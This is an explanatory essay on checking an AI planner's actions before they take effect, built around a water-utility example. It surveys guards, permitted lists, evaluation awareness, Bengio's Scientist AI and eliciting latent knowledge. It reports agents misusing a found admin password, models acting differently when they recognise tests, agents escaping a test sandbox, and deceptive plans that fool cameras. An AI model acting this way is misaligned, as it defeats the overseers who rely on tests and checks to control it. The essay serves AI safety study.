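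The utility can do the same with its database. It can run the AI's commands once inside a transaction, count the changed records, and make the changes permanent only if the count is 100 or less. This removes the gap between a dry run and a real one, because the run it counts is the run that takes effect. *Cordon* (2026) applies this approach to an agent's files. The system keeps changes in a private copy until approval and blocks, or at least records, any operation that it couldn't undo.

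This isn't possible with pumps, because nobody can recover water that has already left a tank. For pumps, the town has to rely on its meters and a backup schedule.

A cheaper remedy is to check, just before execution, whether anything has changed since the preview. Terraform refuses a saved plan if its record has changed in the meantime, with an error that appears in a forum question, *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*. This is safe but blunt, because most changes are harmless. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) tested more selective checks on PostgreSQL. An agent wanted to delete an item, and the deletion was unsafe if another record still referred to that item:

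- A check on the item's own row allowed every unsafe deletion.
- A check that also looked for references stopped the deletion when the reference was already in the database, but missed every reference that another user was adding at that moment.
- A check that coordinated with the other users' changes stopped all the unsafe deletions and took about 0.2 milliseconds longer.

Even a check made just before an action takes effect covers only what its designers included. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) rechecked things like permissions and targets at that point. The check let through all 700 legitimate cases and correctly handled every kind of change it represented. It still allowed invalid effects on 25% of the attacks, which broke security rules that the check didn't represent.

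### Acquired power as a warning sign

No list of effects will cover every harm, but many harms begin when the planner gains access it didn't have before. Kaya and colleagues hid an administrator's password in a database table and gave the agents accounts with limited rights. The agents found and used the password in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly to change the structure of tables, which their own accounts couldn't do. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, used the password in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it. A test for new access could stop such an agent without anyone having to predict what it would do next.

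In *SafeMCP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a guard based on this idea for agents that get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to software. They define an agent's power as the set of tools available to it in its current state. The guard is an 8-billion-parameter language model that runs on the server supplying the tools. When the agent calls a tool, the guard predicts the resulting state and classifies it as safe, unsafe or critical. In a *critical* state, nothing has gone wrong yet, but some available action could cause a catastrophe.

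The guard blocks a call that leads to an unsafe state. If a call leads to a critical state, the guard allows it but withdraws the dangerous tools before the agent's next step. In one example, an agent creates a cryptocurrency account and so will hold its private key. The guard allows this and withdraws the email tool, so the agent can't send the key to anyone.

Wang and colleagues tested the guard on several benchmarks, including their own PowerSeeking Bench, whose 112 prompts push agents to gain access improperly. The table gives shares of tasks, with utility meaning that the agent did what it should have done:

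| Benchmark and agent | Safety, no guard | Safety, guard | Utility, no guard | Utility, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerSeeking Bench, GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 92% | 17% | 35% |
| PowerSeeking Bench, Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 88% | 13% | 19% |
| ToolEmu, GPT-4o | 42% | 99% | 25% | 22% |
| ToolEmu, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 94% | 54% | 42% |

The guard raises utility on PowerSeeking Bench partly because the correct behaviour there is a safe alternative, such as reporting the obstacle. On ToolEmu, which tests ordinary tasks with vague instructions, Claude completed about a fifth fewer tasks with the guard.

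GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are generally far more capable than the guard, so these gains did come from a weaker checker. But Wang and colleagues generated training data with ToolEmu's tools, so the guard had practice in that environment. On Agent-SafetyBench, which was new to the guard, GPT-4o's safety score rose from 31.2% to 77.6%, but it reached only 48% on tasks where the danger was making a system unavailable.

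The guard also lacks the logical basis that a count of changed records has. The set of available tools is known exactly, but a language model predicts which of them are dangerous. In one run, the agent searched for a guest called Jason, and the guard wrongly predicted that the results would be unambiguous. It left the email tool available, and only its second check stopped the agent from sending a private door-access history to what might have been the wrong Jason.

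Some kinds of access allow an exact test. A database can log which account issues each command, so the utility can reject any command the AI issues under an account other than its own. Neither version of the test helps if the planner already has all the power it needs. For example, the town's AI already controls the pumps, so it can turn the water brown without gaining any new access.

### Harms that pass every test

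An effect test misses any harm that nobody listed, such as the brown water from the old main. It can also miss a listed harm that falls below its threshold. For example, a test that flags the deletion of 100 or more customers would pass a plan that deletes the wrong 60.

Lost backups are a less obvious gap in these tests. Of the trials Kaya and colleagues ran with default settings, 392 ended in permanent loss, and in 215 of these the agents lost only the backup copy of a table of orders. In 154, the agents had instructions to remove everything not on a list, and the list omitted the backup. In the other 61, they were freeing disk space and could easily have kept the backup. A test that counts original records would pass all 215 trials, and the utility would discover the loss only when it needed the backup.

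Small steps can also add up to a large loss. An AI that removes 90 records every evening never reaches the threshold, but after a year it has removed 32,850 of the 50,000. The utility can fix this with a running total, for example by referring the work to a person after 1,000 changed records in a month. A running total works only when every step changes the same variable. Suppose the AI switches off the nightly backup on Monday, which loses no records, and on Thursday deletes 80 records that the utility would normally restore. Each plan passes its own test, but together they leave the utility unable to restore the records. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, checking one action at a time also failed to prevent some later violations.

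### Forbidden and permitted lists

All the tests so far forbid certain effects and allow everything else. A permitted list instead rejects any effect it doesn't name, so it stops new routes to harm that a more capable planner might find and a forbidden list would let through. Like loose worst-case bounds, it also rejects some harmless plans.

Kaya and colleagues compared the two approaches by running 22 scripted mistakes on databases, with no AI involved. One approach gave the account only the rights that the database makers recommend for an application, which is a permitted list of operations. The other kept full rights but blocked commands that matched patterns of destructive wording. The table gives the share of damaging cases that each prevented, for some of the types of mistake:

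| Mistake | Restricted rights | Forbidden patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a table or similar object | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting many rows | 25% | 50% |
| Changing many rows | 0% | 100% |
| Changing a table's structure | 100% | 67% |
| Running a cleanup of test data on the real data | 0% | 0% |

The results overstate how well the forbidden patterns work, because the same researchers wrote the patterns and the mistakes in the same week. Published loopholes in the patterns defeated them. The patterns also missed a change to a column's type that destroyed data without using any suspicious word. The restricted rights blocked that change along with every other structural change, but they had a serious weakness. They permitted commands by kind, so an account allowed to delete one row could delete every row.

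A stricter permitted list can remove that weakness for some tasks. *SQL Query Engine* (2026), a system that turns questions in plain English into database queries, opens its connection in read-only mode. The database then rejects any command that would change data, however the language model phrases it. This works well for an AI that only answers questions, but it can't be used for one that has to tidy records.

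Labelling tools by their effects can refine the choice. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) separates tools that only calculate, read, make correctable changes or make irreversible ones. A run counts as safe only if, among other things, the user has confirmed every irreversible step. The labels have to be right, and the right label can depend on circumstances. For example, overwriting an address is correctable only while someone still has the old one.

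The utility can also permit effects instead of commands. For a cleanup of test data, the list would name the test tables as the only things that may change. The utility runs the AI's commands in a transaction, compares the whole database before and after, and cancels the work if anything else changed. This would have stopped the cleanup that ran on the real data. It would also have stopped the deletion of the backups, unless someone had put them on the list. Nobody would have had to foresee either mistake. The Stellar blockchain uses a similar idea. According to its page on *transaction simulation*, the simulator records every entry that a transaction reads or writes, and this record can accompany the real transaction.

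Such a comparison detects any change to the database but misses effects elsewhere. If the AI emails the customer list to a stranger, for example, the database doesn't change. The pipes are even harder to check, because the town can compare only its meter readings, and none of its meters measures sediment.

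## Using the planner's own capability in the check

The utility can count the records an AI changes because the AI's commands are complete before the test begins. But many plans leave some decisions for later. Suppose the town's AI submits pump settings for the night, but will set the pumps hour by hour from 6 a.m., once it can see how much water people are using. The simulator can simulate the night, but to simulate the morning it would have to predict what the AI will decide.

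### Plans that leave choices open

A plan can respond to events and still be easy to simulate. Suppose the AI reads a tank's level in ten bands and can choose one of three pump settings. It could write down a rule that gives a setting for each band, and the simulator could apply the rule to any forecast of demand. For a single hour there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such rules, compared with three fixed settings. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that have to reason about themselves and their successors, makes the general point that possible reactions to observations far outnumber possible actions. The number of possible rules makes simulation difficult only when the AI doesn't name one and leaves the decision to a neural network with billions of parameters.

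The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge met a similar problem when he tried to write about a character of superhuman intelligence. An editor rejected the story, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. *Vinge's Principle*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, states the idea more exactly: in domains too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Similarly, if the simulator could predict the AI's settings for the morning, the town wouldn't need the AI.

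You can still be confident that Deep Blue would beat you. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random, using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's legal moves in each position. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and probably to beat RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is bad news from Deep Blue, which probably saw something you missed, but good news from RandomBlue.

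A simulator that imitates the AI by drawing from its typical settings would simulate RandomBlue. It would underestimate how well the AI achieves its aims, making a careful planner look more dangerous than it is and a hostile one look safer.

Predicting the outcome instead of the moves requires knowing the planner's aims. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win because they wrote its criterion for choosing moves, but nobody wrote down the aims of a large language model in that way. The prediction also covers only what the planner steers towards. If the town's AI aims for a low electricity bill, the town can expect a low bill, but it can't infer from this whether the water will be brown.

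The town can check every choice the AI might make instead of predicting which one it will make. Arbital describes the same approach for an agent that has to approve a more capable successor. The agent can't know what its successor will do, so any statement it makes about the successor's actions should cover every action the successor might take. The worst-case bounds for the water tank already work this way, and the calculation is the same whether the range of inflow reflects uncertainty about the pumps or the AI's freedom to choose. But if the AI may choose any inflow up to 600 cubic metres an hour, a tank at 500 could pass its limit of 700 within 23 minutes, so the preview can approve no more than 23 minutes of operation. Such a check can approve less when a planner needs more freedom to be useful.

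Another approach would be to trust the planner's later decisions because it reasons well. According to *Embedded Agency*, an agent that trusts its future self because it trusts the output of its own reasoning is inconsistent, a problem called the Löbian obstacle. The formal results that avoid this problem cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that settle for a good enough outcome.

### Running the planner inside the simulation

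A reader commenting on Arbital's article objected that anyone could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations on paper. This would take far too long, but the town has computers and a copy of its AI. The town can feed the copy simulated meter readings, let it set simulated pumps, and record what it does.

The result is evidence about how the AI behaves, but it can't predict a particular morning. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the real run may differ from every rehearsal. If the town rehearses 1,000 mornings and none goes wrong, it can be 95% confident that the AI causes harm on fewer than about three mornings in 1,000, which still allows for roughly one harmful morning a year.

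The simulated world has to be good enough that the AI acts as it would in the real one. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, ask how much of the world such a simulation needs. The title refers to a thought experiment in philosophy in which a computer feeds a disembodied brain the signals it would receive from a body, so that the brain may be unable to tell the difference. An AI likewise meets the world only through its inputs and outputs. Rosas and colleagues call the relation between them the *interface*, and define it as the probabilities

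p(y₀, …, yₜ | a₀, …, aₜ)

of each sequence of outcomes y, given each sequence of actions a. Any two simulators with the same interface are indistinguishable to the AI, however capable it is.

Their example is a robot that handles a deck of 13 cards. It can move the front card to the back or shuffle the deck, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. A simulator that tracks the whole deck needs 13! states, about 6.2 billion. A simulator that tracks only what the robot can use needs far fewer. Rosas and colleagues give roughly 13², arguing that only the numbers of red and black cards seen since the last shuffle matter. This seems too low, because the colours repeat in the same order once the robot has gone through the deck, so the simulator has to store that order. Doing so still takes fewer than 10,000 states.

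Merging states that behave alike shrinks a simulator. Two states can merge if every action leads from both, with the same probabilities, to the same outcomes and the same groups of merged states. Merging leaves the interface unchanged, but it doesn't always produce the smallest possible simulator. Rosas and colleagues show that letting some of the internal "probabilities" be negative can often shrink it further. The simulator still computes the right probabilities for what the AI sees, but its internal states no longer describe a course of events that anyone could sample or inspect. They conclude that no single simulator can be both the most efficient and the easiest to understand.

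The saving has a serious drawback for a preview. None of the readings that the town's AI receives measures sediment, so the smallest simulator that reproduces them leaves sediment out. The AI would set the pumps exactly as it would in reality, perhaps reversing the flow in the old main, but the simulation would not show the water turning brown. Running the AI in this simulator predicts only its choices, so the town needs a second model to predict what those choices do to the water.

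Even the first model may be too hard to build. An AI that sees only meter readings has a narrow interface, but if it also reads emails and weather reports, its interface includes everything people might write to it. If the AI asked a contractor about a valve, for example, the simulator would have to write a convincing reply. The theory in *AI in a vat* also assumes that the simulator reproduces the interface perfectly, and the paper leaves approximate versions to future work.

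Small errors become noticeable over a long run. With a one-step error of 1%, the guaranteed overlap between simulation and reality after 24 steps is again 79%. If the two were equally likely, an ideal observer guessing which one it was in would be right at most 61% of the time. After 500 steps, that limit rises above 99%. A more capable planner comes closer to this ideal observer, so the capability gap matters again. The simulator has to be accurate enough to leave the planner no usable clue.

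The simulation also has to keep the planner from reaching systems outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports stricter controls on training and testing since then.

### When the planner recognises the simulation

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is in a test and not in real use. Current models recognise many tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI researchers compared six models' behaviour in a safety test and in comparable real sessions of Codex, the company's programming tool. The models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of cases in the test and 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. OpenAI attributes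 some of this awareness to inconsistencies in simulated tool replies, which can reveal a test even when the conversation comes from real users.

Other measurements from 2026 also show frequent awareness, but they use different methods, so their figures aren't comparable. According to Forkast, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found it in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Anthropic's tests examine the model's internal signals as well as its words. In 43% of test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, those signals suggested that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the LessWrong post that reports these numbers, criticises the company's published report for hardly estimating how the model's behaviour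 changed as a result.

The effect can go either way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, described as very tentative, on a task that gave models an easy way to cheat. When a line was added telling the models that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. If a preview made it equally obvious that it was a test, the newer model could appear to cheat about a fifth as often as it really does.

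In OpenAI's comparison, the models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models that correctly guessed that the test measured whether they respected warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Their guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than recognizing that it was a test. The researchers could match tests to real sessions only roughly.

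Some experiments directly alter a model's awareness that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models acted covertly, and a 2026 study of openly available models in which similar changes had at most small effects on their answers. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 does not always put its awareness into words, so reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to rule awareness out.

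A town that rehearses its AI therefore faces a bias of unknown size and direction. Professional evaluators face the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

The town does have an advantage over the evaluators. Its AI does much the same job every night, so the town can send simulated and real readings through the same software in the same format. It could also measure how well this disguises the tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that estimates both how well a model recognises tests and how easy a given test is to recognise.

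Rare emergencies are still hard to test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that some awareness of being tested may be unavoidable because many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models don't yet do. A night when two pumps fail during a large fire looks like a test because such nights hardly ever happen, but the town most needs to know what its AI would do on those nights.

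### Making the planner commit in advance

The town can avoid part of this problem by having the AI decide only once. It runs the AI in the simulation, records the settings it chooses, checks them, and has the pumps apply them without consulting the AI again. The AI may still recognise the simulation, but it has no later chance to choose different settings.

The recording is useful only while the real readings stay close to the simulated ones. The town could record decisions for low, normal and high demand, and choose among them as the day goes on. This takes 3⁴ = 81 recordings if demand can change category every six hours, and 3²⁴, or about 282 billion, if it can change every hour.

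A written rule covers all the branches at once, and people can read it. To work well in a preview and badly afterwards, the rule would need a condition that is true only outside the preview, like those in blockchain contracts that detect a wallet's simulator. Such a condition is hard to hide in ten lines of pump logic, but readers could easily miss it in 10,000. The town also loses some of the AI's ability to respond to events. The AI might have handled a burst main at 7 a.m. very well, while a rule that doesn't mention burst mains will keep pumping.

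Neither method helps if the recording or the rule reverses the flow in the old main. The simulator needs some of the AI's knowledge to recognise that danger.

### Simulators written by AI

The town could ask the AI to write down what it knows about sediment as an addition to the simulator. The AI might produce a short program with one new variable, the amount of loose sediment in each pipe, and a rule that the water picks it up when the flow reverses or exceeds a certain speed. Engineers could read, correct and run this program, unlike a world model recovered from the AI's choices.

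The engineers can also test the program against past records. Suppose that, given thirty years of pump records, it predicts discoloured water on 40 days, and the complaints file has entries for 31 of those days and for five others. The engineers would then have good reason to believe that the program captures a real effect, whatever they think of the AI that wrote it. They could keep the program when they replaced the AI, so that the check on every later planner would include sediment.

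In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio proposes training AI systems to produce such readable theories. Training would reward hypotheses that can be translated into ordinary language and back with little loss. If a whole theory is too complicated for this, people should at least be able to understand its concepts. Bengio expects a preference for short explanations to help, since a few clear statements take less space than a large set of numbers. He considers it more promising for people to inspect what the AI writes than to interpret the activity inside a neural network.

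Auditing what a program contains is much easier than noticing what it lacks. The thirty years of records test the rule about speed, because the flow has often been fast, but not the rule about reversal, because nobody has reversed the old main. A hostile AI could therefore write a program that leaves out one pipe but still passes every test, and a careful AI could leave out the same pipe because it didn't know about it. Asking several AI systems to look for omissions would help only to the extent that they don't make the same mistakes.

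### One network as agent and guardrail

Bengio would go further and build the check from a model at least as capable as the planner. His reason is that training usually leaves a network with one explanation of its data, although many may fit equally well, and so the network can be confidently wrong. He wants an AI that keeps track of all the plausible explanations, or hypotheses. Each hypothesis H starts with a probability that is smaller the longer it takes to state, proportional to 2^(−L) for a length of L bits. The probability then rises or falls according to how well H explains the data D. Before an agent takes an action a in a context c, the system looks for a hypothesis for which

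P(H, harm | a, c, D) > threshold,

meaning that H is plausible enough, and the harm likely enough under H, for their joint probability to exceed a set limit. If it finds one, it rejects the action.

Suppose two hypotheses about the old main fit the records equally well. One is that the sediment has hardened and will stay in place. The other is that it is loose, and that reversing the flow would have a 90% chance of turning the water brown. If the second takes three more bits to state, its prior probability is one eighth that of the first, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. A network that had settled on the likelier hypothesis would predict clear water. Under Bengio's rule, the joint probability of loose sediment and brown water is 1/9 × 0.9 = 10%, so with a threshold of 1% the schedule is rejected.

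Under the rule, the town also has a way to get the schedule approved. Engineers could briefly reverse the flow in the main at night and let the water run into a drain. If the water ran clear, the joint probability would fall to 1.1%, and it would fall to 0.1% after a second clear run. A simulator with no variable for sediment could not have produced this experiment.

As stated, the rule looks for a single hypothesis above the threshold, so it can miss risk that is spread over many. If 50 hypotheses each have a joint probability of 0.9%, none of them triggers a rejection, although the total probability of harm is 45%. The town should add the probabilities up instead. An exact sum is impossible when the number of hypotheses is infinite, so Bengio proposes training a large network to approximate it, with more computing power making the approximation more accurate.

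Bengio considers a missing hypothesis the serious danger in the approximation, because sampling from the network doesn't reveal what it leaves out. An implausible hypothesis that the network wrongly takes seriously only makes it too cautious, and further training can correct slightly wrong probabilities. He would search for missing hypotheses with a second, more exploratory model. He would also make sure that the network can express every theory in the scientific literature, so that it would predict any harm a person could predict from a plausible published theory. This assumes that the data is sound, because every plausible hypothesis has to fit it.

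*Introducing LawZero*, the post in which Bengio announced his non-profit research organisation, describes *Scientist AI* as a system without goals or memory that estimates how probable statements are. It could serve as a guardrail for other companies' agents by rejecting actions that are likely to cause harm. But Bengio notes in an earlier post that the same estimate of P(H | D) can be used to choose actions as well as to reject unsafe ones, since one can ask the network which action would lead to a wanted outcome. Whoever operates the guardrail could therefore easily use it as a planner of the same ability. He also warns there that if one network does both, a hypothesis that is missing when it chooses an action is also missing when it checks that action.

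How much it helps to make the guardrail as capable as the planner depends on whether the planner is indifferent or careful, as it did for a simulator extracted from the AI. Of the 1,000 harmful schedules in the earlier example, a guardrail built from the planner's own network would stop 800 if the planner is indifferent, while the hydraulic simulator would stop 700. If the planner is careful, the guardrail would stop none of the 200 harmful schedules that the planner missed, but the hydraulic simulator might stop some.

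The guardrail can do somewhat better than this by computing for longer, since the town can use as much computation to check one schedule as the planner used to draft 10,000. Bengio compares this to AlphaGo, the Go program that improved on its network's first guess by searching possible continuations. The extra search finds consequences that the network could have computed but didn't. Like extra runs of the hydraulic simulator, it doesn't broaden the guardrail's knowledge.

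### Whether the guardrail reports what it knows

All this assumes that the guardrail's answer reflects its knowledge. In 2021, Paul Christiano and other researchers at the Alignment Research Center gave the problem of ensuring this a name, *eliciting latent knowledge*. They illustrated it with an AI that controls the doors, sensors and robot arms of a vault holding a diamond. One part of the AI predicts what the security camera will show after a given sequence of actions. The rest searches for a sequence after which the camera is predicted to show the diamond in its place.

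Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would show the diamond in place, so the owners would approve the plan. But to predict this video correctly, the predictor may well have had to represent the theft and the photograph. If so, the predictor contains the information the owners need, even though its video misleads them.

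The owners could train a second network, called a reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They can train it on cases where they know the answer, but two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One reports what the predictor represents about the diamond, and the other reports what a person would conclude from the video. These reporters disagree only when the video deceives people, and the owners have no correct labels for those cases.

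More examples of the same kind can't separate the two reporters. The researchers considered favouring the simpler one, hoping that plain translation would be simpler than imitating a person. But if the predictor is very large and its concepts are unlike human ones, translation might be more complicated than a model of one person watching a screen.

The town could meet the same problem without a thief. Suppose an operator checks the water's colour at 8 a.m. each day by filling a bottle from a tap at the waterworks. The AI finds a cheap schedule that sends clean water past that tap at 8 and brown water to Mill Street at 9. If asked whether the town's water will be clear, a guardrail trained on the operators' reports could answer yes, because the operator will report clear water.

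Bengio's design addresses part of this. The Scientist AI would treat what people say as observations of their behaviour, not as truths, so "the operator wrote that the water was clear" and "the water was clear" would be separate statements with separate probabilities. This improves on a model trained to give answers that people approve of. But the system still has to learn what the second statement means, largely from text that people wrote when they believed the water was clear. Someone has to check that it has learned the right meaning, and it could have gone wrong on the questions where people can't tell what is true.

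The town can check for brown water by sending someone to a randomly chosen tap a few times a week, and it can train the reporter on what they find. A reporter that merely predicted the 8 a.m. sample would then give wrong answers in training, and the training would correct it. A reporter that learned to predict the result of a random visit would be wrong only about harms that a visit also misses. For example, a visitor can't see that repeated reversals are wearing down the lining of the old main, which may not crack for another ten years.
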